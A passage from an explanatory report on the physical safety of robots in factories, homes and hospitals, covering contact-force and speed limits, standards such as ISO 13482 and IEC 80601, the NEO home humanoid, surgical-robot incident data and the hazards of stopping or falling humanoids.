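Pressure is force divided by area. If the edge of a kitchen knife is 0.05 mm wide and 2 cm of it presses on the back of someone's hand, the contact area is 0.01 square centimetres. At the clamping limit of 140 newtons, the pressure is 14,000 newtons per square centimetre, over 70 times the limit of 190 for that part of the hand. To stay under 190, the robot would have to press with less than 2 newtons, roughly the weight of an apple.

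Even 2 newtons might not be safe. The volunteers in Mainz felt pain from a plunger pressing on them, so the limits don't cover cuts. ISO's *Safety of machinery*, a draft on contact with moving machines in general, sets the minimum contact area for evaluation at 0.8 square centimetres, 80 times the area of the knife edge in this example.

When a contact exceeds the pressure limit, DGUV suggests first lowering the robot's force and speed. If that is not enough, the integrator should change the design, for example with larger contact surfaces or padding. A knife has to stay sharp to be useful, but the robot can carry it in a sheath. Otherwise, the integrator has to keep people away from the blade.

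### Children, frail people and patients

None of the contact limits apply to children, since ISO 10218-2 covers only working adults. The experiments on adults don't fill the gap.

Putting a child's weight into the formula without changing the other values would be a mistake, because the robot would be allowed to hit a small child at a higher speed than an adult. With m_H at 15 kg instead of 40, and the adult values for everything else, the example arm's limit for the chest rises from 0.58 to 0.69 metres per second, because a lighter body is easier to knock away. A sensible limit would need force and stiffness values for children, which the specification doesn't have.

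Height also matters, because an arm that would hit an adult's chest may hit a child's face, and even for adults the limit for the face is less than a quarter of the limit for the chest. For robots on tables, DGUV suggests directing large movements downwards, away from the operator's head. In a room with a toddler, that could direct them towards the child's head.

The best evidence on children comes from crash tests. In *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, Paez-Granados and Billard (2022) drove a wheeled robot into dummies of a child aged three to five and an average man. The robot weighed 60 kg alone and 133 kg with a dummy rider. At 3.1 metres per second, the estimated risk of serious injury to the child was 14% for the head and, when the robot carried the rider, about 50% for the chest. At 1.0 and 1.5 metres per second, they found no significant risk of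 serious injury to the child or the man.

The robot hit the adult dummy in the legs instead. The estimated risk of a broken shin bone was 8% at 1.0 metres per second and 33% at 3.1. Falls were dangerous for both dummies, whatever the robot's speed. The formula for contact speed does not account for falls, because it covers the collision only up to the moment of greatest compression.

Paez-Granados and Billard also built a computer model, in which a robot moving at 0.15 metres per second gives a child under 18 kg a concussion if it hits the head. This is hard to believe, because small children bump into furniture faster than that every day, and the dummy's head readings were very low even at 1.0 metres per second. The model's estimate for skull fractures is more plausible. The risk reaches 5%, a cut-off the car industry uses, at 1.41 metres per second. Above 20 kg, the robot's weight made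 little difference, as expected when it hits something as light as a child's head.

Less is known about frail people. Lucas and colleagues note that older people generally feel pain at lower pressures. Paez-Granados and Billard put the risk of a broken shin for people over 70 at 1.7 to 1.9 times the baseline. These findings suggest that limits should be lower, but they don't establish how much lower.

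The pain data apply even less directly to patients, because the studies usually screen them out. Lucas and colleagues rightly rejected volunteers with clotting disorders or past injuries, so their thresholds don't cover someone who bruises easily or has a healing wound. Pain may also be a poor warning of injury for such patients, particularly under anaesthetic or with nerve damage.

### Keeping a distance

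If no contact is acceptable, the robot has to stop in time. The 2016 specification calculates the necessary distance by adding up six terms:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- **S_h** is how far the person moves while the robot reacts and stops.
- **S_r** is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake.
- **S_s** is how far it moves while braking.
- **C** is how far someone can reach into the danger area before the sensor detects them.
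- **Z_d** is the possible error in the person's measured position.
- **Z_r** is the possible error in the robot's position.

If a robot moves at 1 metre per second towards a person, and nothing measures the person's speed, the specification's default is that the person is walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second. Suppose the robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop. The person covers 0.64 metres in that time. The robot covers 0.1 metres before it brakes and, if it slows down evenly, another 0.15 metres while braking. The gap between them shrinks by 0.89 metres before the robot stops.

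The last three terms can easily double this. Suppose a scanner detects people at ankle height. An outstretched hand might be 0.85 metres ahead of the ankle. With another 0.12 metres for errors in position, the distance comes to 1.86 metres.

Most of the first 0.89 metres comes from the person's movement, so the right distance depends heavily on how fast the people in the room move. If someone runs at 3 metres per second, the same robot needs 1.45 metres before margins. Each extra tenth of a second that the system takes to react adds 0.26 metres in the walking case, which is a problem for slow AI models. Slowing the robot down reduces both the distance it travels and the time it takes to stop. At 0.25 metres per second with the same brakes, the distance before margins is only 0.31 metres.

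The specification allows the distance to be fixed or variable, according to the definitions Certifico reproduces. A fixed distance must be large enough for the worst-case speeds. A variable distance can shrink when the robot slows down or the person walks away, but it depends on sensors that track both reliably.

Engineers can also combine the two methods. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* points out that most systems for limiting contact force assume that a collision is always possible, so the robot moves slowly even when everyone is across the room. Some researchers let the robot move fast while people are far away and slow it to a safe contact speed as people approach. For the example arm, that speed could be 0.58 metres per second if it can only bump an adult's chest, or 0.15 metres per second if it might trap a hand. If the arm is carrying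 an uncovered knife, no contact speed is safe, so it has to stop.

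## What changes when the robot works in a home?

A factory gets much of its safety from things outside the robot. ISO 10218 relies on trained adults, restricted access and a risk assessment for each cell, and a home usually has none of these. No line on the floor marks where the robot works, and the person who sets it up probably has no training in installing robots.

Homes also contain things that factories keep out, such as stairs, stoves, medicines, pets and small children. An integrator can expect a factory cell to be much the same three months after assessing it, but a home can change within hours, for example when someone leaves a toy on the stairs.

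*A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), written for a study group of the engineering association IEEE, compares nine uses of humanoid robots. For general-purpose home assistants, it lists the top risks as privacy and cybersecurity, overreliance on the robot, and the robot's limited abilities in a cluttered home. Physical safety isn't on this list, although the study calls it "non-negotiable" for robots that look after children. Sorting risks by job makes sense in a warehouse but not in a home, where a robot that folds laundry may share the living room with a toddler. The danger to the toddler depends on the robot's weight, speed and balance, whatever job it was bought to do.

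### The standard for service robots

ISO 13482 is the nearest equivalent of ISO 10218 for homes. The 2014 edition covers three types of personal care robot: mobile servant robots, which fetch and carry things; physical assistant robots, such as exoskeletons, which help people move; and person carrier robots. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), a draft of the second edition, covers service robots at work as well as at home but drops person carriers. It applies to stationary, mobile and wearable robots, so a humanoid that tidies the kitchen would count as mobile. ISO registered a final draft in July 2025 but had not published the new edition by June 2026, so the 2014 edition was still current.

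The 2024 draft excludes toys, flying robots, medical devices, military robots and anything that travels faster than 20 km/h, along with cleaning robots and lawnmowers that have their own standards. But it applies to a robot with several intended uses if any of them is within its scope. This is a sensible rule for general-purpose robots, because a company that sells the same humanoid to warehouses and families couldn't treat it as a purely industrial machine.

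Much of the draft covers hazards one by one, including batteries, collisions, loss of balance, autonomous decisions and mental stress. For most of them, the maker first tries to design the hazard out, then adds safeguards, and finally gives the user information about the remaining risk. That information is much less useful in a home than in a factory, because young children can't read it and there is no employer to discipline people who ignore it.

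ISO makes the manufacturer and supplier responsible for meeting the draft's requirements. An integrator has usually seen the room where the robot will work, but the maker of a home robot hasn't, so it has to design for the worst home it can reasonably expect.

UL, an American safety certification company, has a separate standard, UL 3300, for service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots. But Prather and Keller say a UL consumer certification for home humanoids still needs to be developed.

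### Contact, speed and stopping

| | Factory (ISO 10218) | Home (2024 draft of ISO 13482) |
|---|---|---|
| **Contact** | Only in a suitable collaborative application, with suggested limits for 12 body regions | Whatever contact the manufacturer permits |
| **Speed** | At most 250 mm/s in reduced-speed operation | A speed is hazardous if it creates an unacceptable risk |
| **Stopping** | Emergency, protective and normal stops, with default performance levels | Stopping functions, with performance requirements in a normative annex |

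In a factory, an integrator can often rule out contact between robots and people, but the draft accepts that service robots need to work close to people and touch them, for example when helping someone out of a chair.

The draft defines a hazardous speed by purpose and gives no number. This is reasonable for a standard that covers both tabletop robots and humanoids, but someone still has to determine the number. The factory figures are of limited help because there are no contact limits for children. ISO also cautions users of the standard on how fast people approach machines to consider whether the data suit children and elderly people.

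Keeping a distance from people is also difficult. In the earlier example, a robot moving at 1 metre per second had to stay 1.86 metres away from someone walking towards it. At 0.25 metres per second, with the same margins for reach and measurement errors, it still needs 1.28 metres, more than the width of many hallways. A home robot therefore usually has to be safe to bump into.

The rules on stopping are more alike. The draft uses much the same questions as ISO 13849-1 to decide how reliable a safety function must be, but the answers can differ in a home. The slow arm that packed tissues needed only level b because a worker could easily move away. If a toddler couldn't move away, the same method would give level c, or level e if the arm could seriously injure the child.

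### A humanoid for the home

The company 1X divides the rules for its humanoid robot, NEO, between itself and the owner. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) announced a price of $20,000, or $499 a month, with the first deliveries in 2026.

1X's home robot NEO weighs 30 kg, less than half the 66 kg average that Prather and Keller give for humanoids. Its product page, *NEO Home Robot*, describes a soft polymer body, covered joints that can't pinch fingers, and low-energy motors that pull on tendons. If a robot can't keep its distance from people, making contact milder is the right place to start.

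Even with padding, NEO should slow down near people. It walks at 1.4 metres per second, but if the factory formula counted all 30 kg of its mass, the speed limit for bumping into an adult's chest would be about 0.43 metres per second. For a collision at walking speed to stay within the limit of 280 newtons, the padding and the chest would have to compress by a total of 12 cm. The chest provides only about 1 cm of that, so the suit would have to be implausibly thick.

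The product page also lists a top running speed of 6.2 metres per second and a top hand speed of 8 metres per second. The running speed, about 22 km/h, is too fast for the draft of ISO 13482 to cover. These are presumably hardware limits rather than the speeds NEO would use in a home, and Merritt (2026) describes it as slow-moving. But if software keeps it slow, that software is a safety function and needs to be as reliable as one. A Class I factory robot doesn't need software to limit its speed because it is physically incapable of going faster.

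1X lists NEO's head injury criterion, a crash-test score based on how sharply the head accelerates, as below 250. American car safety rules allow up to 700 for an adult dummy and 390 for a one-year-old dummy. The figure is encouraging, but 1X doesn't give the speed of the impact or the part of the robot that hits the head. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) describe the specifications as a "general illustration" of the product and not a warranty.

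NEO can't pick up sharp, hot or overly heavy things, according to its maker's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, in Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. It should therefore refuse to hand a knife to anyone, child or adult. This is a fixed constraint as long as the owner can't switch it off. It is crude, because it also stops NEO from handing a knife to an adult who is cooking, but the robot doesn't have to work out who is asking.

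The robot has to recognise the object, and a hot pan can look just like a cold one. The rule also makes some chores awkward. Merritt mentions unloading the dishwasher, which in most homes involves knives. Either the owner has to take the knives out first or the robot has to leave them in the dishwasher.

The pre-order terms also restrict NEO to personal, domestic use, but homes can still differ in how many children live there and whether there is a stair gate.

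### The remote operator

If NEO doesn't know how to do a chore, the owner can schedule a session in which a 1X employee guides it remotely. 1X says that NEO "works autonomously by default", but outside reports suggest that it needs a lot of help. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* estimates that NEO probably can't do a task longer than 30 seconds alone. In October 2026, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом*, an article in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, still described NEO as working under an operator in a VR headset.

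The employee operating NEO can see and hear what its cameras and microphones pick up. The Jerusalem Post reports that the owner can use an app to decide when an operator may take control and for which tasks. The owner can also blur people in the operator's view and mark areas that NEO may not enter. Owners can steer the robot themselves from anywhere in the world, using the app and a VR device.

These are site rules, and the owner is the obvious person to set them, but they protect the owner better than they protect anyone else. A babysitter doesn't have the app and may not realise that someone in California is watching.

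Privacy can also conflict with physical safety. A blurred figure still shows the operator where a person is, but the blurring may hide that they are holding a cup of hot coffee. The Robot Report lists no-go zones among NEO's privacy features, yet an owner might well use one to keep the robot away from the stairs. A no-go zone for the stairs has to be much more reliable than one for a bedroom, because a robot that strays into a bedroom once a year is embarrassing, but one that strays onto the stairs once a year could fall on somebody.

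An operator can't replace an automatic protective stop either. If the network delay and the operator's reaction add half a second before the robot brakes, the distance it needs in the earlier example grows by 1.3 metres. The robot should therefore detect people and stop by itself, even while an operator is steering.

The owner's control over data is less clear. The Jerusalem Post reports that 1X will ask buyers who pre-order to let operators look into their homes so it can collect training data. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025) quotes 1X's assurance that owners who don't want to help improve NEO "can always opt out". But opting out later may not achieve much. Kathleen McGee, a technology lawyer, told TechRadar that training a model on someone's data is "virtually impossible to completely unwind".

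TechRadar also asked its WhatsApp followers how they felt about a robot learning from data in their homes. Of the 870 who answered, 340 called it awful and a total breach of privacy. These people chose to respond, so the share among buyers could be quite different.

### The lawsuit against Figure

Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company in federal court in California on 21 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that he alleges Figure dismissed several of his safety concerns and proposals because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly. He says he warned executives that the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull, and that Figure fired him in September, days after his most direct complaints (OODA Loop). Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* reports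 that, according to the complaint, the Figure 02 robot exceeded the force needed for such a fracture in testing.

Figure denies the allegations. A spokesperson said the company dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance" and would "thoroughly discredit" his claims in court, according to Notebookcheck. Gruendel is seeking damages and a jury trial. There seems to have been no ruling or settlement since.

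Even if the claim about force is true, the robot could still be safe in use. Many industrial arms could fracture a skull, and factories put them behind fences. But Figure introduced its next model, Figure 03, for household chores, and homes don't have these fences. They don't have an integrator either, so if a maker of home robots did ignore its own safety engineers, probably nobody would catch the mistake.

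### What carries over and what is new

The factory rules that carry over best to the home are those for robot failures, since a motor fault is much the same in a kitchen as in a factory cell. A home robot still needs an emergency stop, a protective stop and a way to stop without dropping what it is holding. It also shouldn't start moving again by itself just because the person in front of it has stepped aside. The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 has a section on preventing such restarts.

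A factory robot doesn't need a rule for recognising children, because factories keep children out. A home robot may not need one for physical safety either, because it could treat everyone as a child and always move slowly and gently near people. Moving this slowly would be expensive on a production line, but few families mind if the laundry takes an extra hour.

A home robot can't treat every adult as a child when deciding whose instructions to follow, because it would refuse to do much of its job. Before it fetches sleeping pills, for example, it has to know whether an adult or a child is asking. If it can't tell, it should refuse, since an adult who is wrongly refused can get the pills from the cupboard.

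Visitors raise a similar problem. Jang and colleagues say that NEO can open the door for guests from its first day and can recognise when someone is addressing it. But that doesn't mean it can tell who they are or whether they are a guest. A factory checks visitors at the gate, before they get near the robot, whereas in a home the robot may be the one opening the door. Anyone in the house, including a visitor or a child, should be able to tell it to stop, but only people the owner has chosen should be able to tell it to let someone in.

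## What changes in a hospital?

Robots in the same hospital can have different safety needs. A delivery robot should never touch anybody, while a rehabilitation robot may hold a patient's legs for an hour and a surgical robot cuts into patients.

### Three robots under one roof

A hospital delivery robot carries things like linen, meals and medicines along corridors. Most existing hospital robots do this kind of support work, according to *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026). A delivery robot isn't a medical robot, because its maker doesn't intend it to diagnose or treat anyone. ISO 10218 excludes healthcare, so the closest fit is probably ISO 13482, the standard for service robots.

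Anyone in the corridor is at risk, such as a visitor's child or a patient on crutches. Going by the crash tests described earlier, a wheeled robot that hits someone over 70 at 1.0 metres per second has about a 14 or 15% chance of breaking their shin.

A rehabilitation robot might be an exoskeleton, a powered frame strapped to the legs of someone relearning to walk after a stroke. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for these robots, IEC 80601-2-78 (IEC, 2019), describes the part that moves the patient as providing "actively controlled physical interactions". The contact lasts for the whole session and is itself the treatment. Diagrams in the standard show the patient and the robot sharing control, sometimes with an operator, such as a therapist, also steering or adjusting the robot.

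Surgical robots have their own standard, IEC 80601-2-77. According to IEC (2019), the committee that developed it agreed that the equipment "only assists the surgeon", who keeps some level of control or supervision. Regulators objected to the word "robot" because they felt it implied that the machine was performing the operation.

| | Delivery robot | Rehabilitation robot | Surgical robot |
|---|---|---|---|
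| **Standard** | Probably ISO 13482 | IEC 80601-2-78 | IEC 80601-2-77 |
| **Who is most at risk** | Anyone in the corridor | The patient wearing it | The patient on the table |
| **Contact** | None needed | Continuous, to move or support the body | Inside the body, including cutting |
| **Who is in charge** | The staff who send it out | The patient and robot, often with a therapist | The surgeon |

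Which standard applies depends on the user's impairment, not the building. The rehabilitation standard addresses patients' impairments, and a note in it excludes normal age-related ones. The same exoskeleton could therefore be a medical robot on a stroke patient and a personal care robot, under ISO 13482, on a healthy 80-year-old who wants help with the stairs. The rehabilitation standard also draws on a companion standard for medical equipment in homes, so the stroke patient's exoskeleton is still a medical robot at home.

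### Accepting harm for a benefit

A surgeon has to injure a patient to treat them. Doctors accept this when the expected benefit to the patient outweighs the expected harm. Suppose that out of 1,000 patients, 10 would die from an operation if everyone had it, and 200 would die from the disease if no one did. Operating would wound all 1,000, but most would gladly accept that.

Medical device manufacturers reason similarly under ISO 14971, the risk management standard for their products. They first reduce each risk as far as practicable. If the remaining risk is too high by their usual criteria, they can weigh it against the medical benefit.

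A rule against ever injuring a human can't accommodate surgery, which injures patients in order to treat them. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) imagine a robot that strictly follows Asimov's laws and whose patient needs life-saving surgery. The robot may refuse to operate because surgery would injure the patient, but the First Law also forbids letting the patient die.

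One proposal is to amend the law so that the robot minimises harm, which would let it operate on patients. This is an improvement, but taken literally it would also let a robot kill one healthy visitor to save five patients who need organs. In ordinary treatment, the person who bears the harm must also be the one who benefits, and normally has to consent.

This is why the delivery robot has the strictest rule on contact, even though it is the least dangerous of the three. A collision with a linen trolley has no benefit for a visitor that could justify even a bruise.

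Sermanet and colleagues point out that a factory might want its robots to freeze when people are around, while a hospital may need them to work near people. This distinction is too coarse, because robots within a hospital also need different rules. A surgical robot could never perform surgery if it froze whenever a person was near, but a delivery robot can wait when someone steps in front of it.

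### When the robot has to keep working

IEC 60601-1, the general standard for medical electrical equipment, requires both basic safety and essential performance. Basic safety is freedom from unacceptable risks caused directly by physical hazards, such as electric shock or crushing. Essential performance covers any clinical function whose loss or deterioration, beyond limits the manufacturer specifies, would create an unacceptable risk. For example, a ventilator that switches itself off fails on essential performance even if it doesn't shock or crush anyone, because the patient stops breathing.

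A robot breakdown in a hospital can delay urgent care, a risk that most factory robots don't have. If the arm that trims car door seals breaks down, the company loses some seals. A hospital delivery robot that breaks down usually only delays lunch, but a hospital that sends urgent blood by robot should have a person ready to fetch it.

The surgical standard adds two requirements for essential performance. The risk must stay acceptable if either the information needed for the surgery, presumably including the camera image, or the robot's control over its instruments deteriorates.

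*Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026) describes a case of the second problem. A veterinarian was using remotely controlled arms to remove a pig's gallbladder when the data coming back from the arms stalled. Recovery required a software restart and took 3.7 minutes, in a robotic session of 32.5 minutes. The researchers left the stall out of their motion analysis, which is reasonable for measuring accuracy, but a regulator would probably want to know about the stall first. It is also difficult to decide what the arms should do during a stall.

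Both robot standards build on IEC 60601-1 and may modify, replace or delete its requirements. If they conflict with it, the robot standard takes priority because it is more specific. The medical standards therefore share a set of rules and vary them by what the equipment does to the patient. That seems a better basis for varying them than the type of building.

### Current editions and AI

Both standards date from 2019 and are being revised. ISO's *IEC 80601-2-77:2019/Amd 1:2023* (2023) amended the surgical standard. A draft second edition of it, ISO's *IEC/DIS 80601-2-77*, had reached the ballot stage by June 2026. IEC (2024) updated the rehabilitation standard, mainly to match newer versions of the standards it relies on, and a second edition is in development.

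The rehabilitation standard already requires manufacturers to consider the robot's degree of autonomy when they manage its risks. Under the standard, a robot working alone could do a task with either less or more risk than a human operator. Manufacturers must also consider what could happen if the operator loses track of what the robot is doing, a problem that tends to get worse as the operator has less to do.

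In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI in a medical device as part of that device, for the use its maker intends. It can approve a plan for future changes to the AI, so the maker doesn't need a new review for each change the plan covers. In the EU, robots that are medical devices must comply with the Medical Device Regulation. The AI Act also classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment. High-risk systems must meet requirements such as human oversight, though the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone these requirements.

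Approval for an intended use doesn't easily transfer to a different use. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, a humanoid held surgical forceps from a line that the FDA has cleared. But the forceps were designed for a human hand, so the clearance isn't evidence that a humanoid can use them safely.

### What has gone wrong so far

The best-known study of harm from surgical robots, *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016), covers 2000 to 2013. The researchers wrote software to search 2.9 million reports in the FDA's database of device incidents, then reviewed the results by hand. They found 10,624 reports about surgical robots, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. US surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic operations during those years. From 2007, the rate of reported injuries and deaths stayed at about 83 per 100,000 operations.

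In 14.7% of the reports, burnt or broken pieces of an instrument fell into the patient. Electrical arcing accounted for 10.5%, instruments operating unintentionally for 8.6%, and video problems for 2.6%. Falling fragments mainly concern basic safety, while unintended movements and a lost image threaten essential performance.

Surgical teams switched to a non-robotic method in 7.3% of the reported cases. Switching requires someone in the room who can finish the operation without the robot, so a surgeon with the authority to take over also needs the skill to do it.

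In robotic heart, chest, head and neck surgery, the rate of deaths, injuries and switches to another method was 233 per 100,000 operations, compared with 106 for gynaecology and urology. Heart surgery is riskier with or without a robot, so this doesn't show that the robot is worse at it. But a hospital that assessed the robot only once, for all types of operation, would miss the difference.

These figures have serious limitations. *Reported Events Associated With Spine Robots* explains that a report requires only that the device may have contributed to a death or injury, or that it malfunctioned in a way that could cause one if it happened again. But many incidents go unreported, so Alemzadeh and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds. They also warn that the data can't show whether robotic surgery is safer than other surgery.

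Later studies are narrower. Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, found 546 events in reports on robotic hip replacements from 2017 to 2021, of which 304 were hardware failures during surgery. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, a more recent review, notes that gynaecology reports from 2010 to 2020 also mostly involved faulty instruments, and still describes the 2000–2013 data as the most comprehensive. Newer data of that scope would be useful, because surgeons performed about 3.15 million operations worldwide in 2025 with just the leading surgical robot, the da Vinci.

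### Experiments in autonomous surgery

A surgeon steers the da Vinci robot from a console. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* that surgeons still control operations in hospitals. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026) describes autonomous surgery as largely confined to academic research, partly because of ethical and regulatory concerns.

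Research is moving quickly, though. Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, trained a model to remove a rabbit's appendix with two robot arms. Surgeons first operated on four live rabbits using ordinary instruments with motion sensors attached, which produced 849 usable recordings. The model then operated on four other live rabbits.

In each operation, the surgeon placed the instruments, handed over control and pressed a key to give the model the current phase, such as lifting or cutting. The surgeon could take back control at any moment. The model completed three of the four operations, in 15 to 34 seconds each. In the fourth, a limit on the arm's joints stopped the model at the hand-over, and the team finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

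The model cut tissue with an electric current. It could switch the current on only if its request was strong enough and came twice in a row, the cutting jaws were closed, the system was armed, and an interlock under the operator's control allowed it. A hospital could keep these checks the same for every patient while letting the surgeon decide whether to arm the system.

The surgeon's role mattered because the program Yee and colleagues had built to recognise the phase from video agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time. In simulation, the robot reached and gripped the tissue safely in 81% of runs when given the correct phase, but in only 25% when a similar program supplied it.

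The team also ran into a version of the First Law problem when choosing among 31 designs in simulation. The main safety measure was how often the robot pushed an instrument too far sideways at the port, the small opening where the instrument enters the body. A robot that does nothing never violates this limit. One medical VLA violated it in only 12% of runs, but never closed its jaws on tissue. The team therefore chose the design that most often did the job without a violation, even though it violated the limit in 19% of runs and a more cautious design did so in 6%. On the live rabbits, the sideways error never exceeded 0.84 mm, well below the 5 mm at which the system would have aborted.

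Four rabbits are far too few to establish a success rate, and patients differ. In *Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access* (2026), a robot steered a device through laboratory models of the veins leading to the brain and succeeded in 14 of 20 runs. On one of its two tasks, it succeeded in four of five runs in the anatomy it had trained on, but only two of five in an unfamiliar one. The difference could be chance with so few runs, but it is still worrying because a new patient's anatomy is always unfamiliar.

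Helping a surgeon may be a better place for a robot to start. In *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026), a robot managed the thread while a surgeon stitched artificial tissue, and it succeeded on 23 of 25 stitches. When it missed, the surgeon could pick up the thread, which is much easier than repairing a wrong cut.

### Rules that follow the patient

Suppose a hospital bought one humanoid to do all three jobs. This is somewhat plausible. In a study by Liang and colleagues, a surgeon remotely controlled a Unitree G1, a general-purpose humanoid, to remove the gallbladders of two live pigs. It completed both operations, with some minor bleeding and spilled bile in the second. But it strayed by about 10 mm when tracing a circle, while clinical robots are accurate to about 1 mm. Four people who had worked with the system rated its clinical readiness at 2.5 out of 5 on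 average.

Sterility would become a problem once this humanoid moved from the corridor to the operating room. For the pigs, the team put gloves over its arms, which isn't good enough for human surgery. Current humanoids have no parts that can go in an autoclave, the pressurised steam chamber that hospitals use to sterilise instruments. But the rule depends on whether the robot touches the blade or the wound. The same robot could safely deliver a scalpel in a sealed sterile packet, because the packet keeps the blade clean whatever is on the robot's hands.

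The limit on force would have to change with each patient. A rehabilitation robot must push hard enough to move a leg, but a safe push for one stroke patient could break the bone of another who has osteoporosis. Factory contact limits don't help, because they are meant to keep contact mild. A therapist who knows the patient has to choose the setting, preferably below a maximum that the manufacturer has fixed.

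Consent works differently in each job too. A patient in an exoskeleton is awake and can change their mind halfway through a session, so the robot should respond when they say stop. A patient under anaesthetic has to rely on what they agreed to beforehand and on the surgeon's judgement. People in the corridor haven't agreed to anything, so a robot there can't treat their presence as permission to touch them.

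A clinician's authority is also narrower than their rank in the hospital suggests. A surgeon may tell a surgical robot to cut the patient on the table, but shouldn't be able to raise the force on a stroke patient's exoskeleton elsewhere in the hospital. That decision belongs to the stroke patient and the therapist treating them, including when the therapist later visits the patient at home.

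## Is stopping always the safe response?

Robots in factories, homes and hospitals all need a way to stop. Stopping when a person is too close, when someone gives the order, or when something fails is probably the strongest candidate for a rule that applies everywhere. It works well for an arm bolted to the floor, because an arm that isn't moving can't hit anyone. It works less well for a robot that is holding up a load or its own weight.

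### Three ways to stop an arm

IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop:

- **Category 0:** cut power to the motors at once.
- **Category 1:** use the motors to bring the machine to rest, then cut the power.
- **Category 2:** bring the machine to rest and leave the power on, so that the motors hold it in position.

Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ* describes how the company's robot arms use stop categories. If someone walks through a light curtain, the arm makes a category 2 stop so it can resume quickly. The red emergency button triggers a category 1 stop. If the arm exceeds a safety limit or detects a fault, it makes a category 1 or 0 stop.

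Category 0 is the crudest stop. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Subfunction* explains that the joints would keep turning under their own momentum, so the brakes have to act at the same moment. Each joint brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its programmed path. But a category 0 stop can work even if the software that steers the arm has crashed. Category 2 needs the power, the motors and the controller to keep working, which is presumably why, according to wenglor's *Stop Category*, it isn't allowed for emergency stops.

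Even a fixed arm can do harm by stopping. If it comes to rest on someone's hand and locks its brakes, the hand stays trapped, so people nearby need a way to move the arm without power. A gripper that opens when the power fails will drop whatever it holds. Prather and Keller quote an ISO report on grippers, which says robots should ensure "that loss of power does not lead to loss of load". A gripper that needs power to open but not to stay shut would meet this.

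With those two problems solved, an arm with its brakes on and its power off is usually in a safe state, the condition a machine should enter when something goes wrong.

### Robots that fall when they lose power

A walking robot has to keep adjusting its balance to stay upright, so switching it off can make it fall over. Brakes may even make the fall worse, because a robot with locked joints topples stiffly instead of slumping as it might with limp knees.

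Agility Robotics makes Digit, a two-legged robot that moves bins in warehouses and factories. The company's *Built for the Real World* describes an early version with a safety controller outside the robot's body. If the robot had trouble communicating with the controller, it fell, so a device meant to make Digit safer created a new hazard. The company then put a safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* reports that after someone presses the emergency button, the motors keep their power until Digit can stop without falling over. Agility still kept these robots behind barriers because it couldn't guarantee the safety of people around them.

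A humanoid needs its balance to perform a category 1 stop, and its balance may be what has failed. A robot arm that can't manage a controlled stop can fall back on category 0, but a category 0 stop would make a humanoid fall.

The average humanoid is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg, according to Prather and Keller. Suppose it topples like a rigid, uniform rod of height h and mass m, pivoting at its feet. Its centre of mass drops by h/2, which releases an energy of:

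E = mgh/2 = 66 × 9.81 × 0.815 ≈ 530 joules

All of this goes into rotation. A rod pivoting about one end has a moment of inertia of mh²/3, so if it is turning at a rate ω when it lands, ½(mh²/3)ω² = mgh/2. The top of the robot moves at ωh, which comes to:

v = √(3gh) ≈ 6.9 metres per second

This is faster than a brick dropped from the same height, which would land at 5.7 metres per second. The energy is about 70 times that of a 60-kilogram humanoid walking into someone at 0.5 metres per second. A 23-kilogram bin held a metre off the ground would add roughly 220 joules.

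A person underneath wouldn't absorb all of this energy, since much of it would go into the floor and the robot's own body. The robot would also hit a standing adult before it reached full speed, but it would hit someone lying on the floor at about full speed.

When the robot falls, it can reach 1.63 metres from its feet, or further if its arms are stretched out above its head. A fall that starts from a lean of five degrees takes about 1.2 seconds. In that time, most people couldn't find a stop button, and someone walking at 1.6 metres per second would cover 1.9 metres, possibly towards the robot.

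### Making falls less dangerous

The simplest solution is to give the robot a wide, wheeled base that stays upright without power. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes legged humanoids as less predictable and riskier near people than similar wheeled machines. A robot in a ward or a warehouse without stairs may not need legs.

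Prather and Keller's study for the IEEE supports drawing the line at robots that have to balance. They decline to define "humanoid" and suggest classifying all robots by their physical capabilities, behaviour and application. Their example scale for mobility runs from fixed robots, through mobile ones that stay upright when switched off, to robots that balance, step and climb. Cutting the power stops being safe once a robot has to balance, whether or not it has a head and two arms, so it is also unsafe for a robot that balances on two wheels.

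A robot that needs legs can lower itself before it loses power. Squatting to half its height would halve both how far it reaches when it falls and the energy of the fall, though its top would still hit the ground at 4.9 metres per second. Sitting down is better if the robot is then stable enough not to topple.

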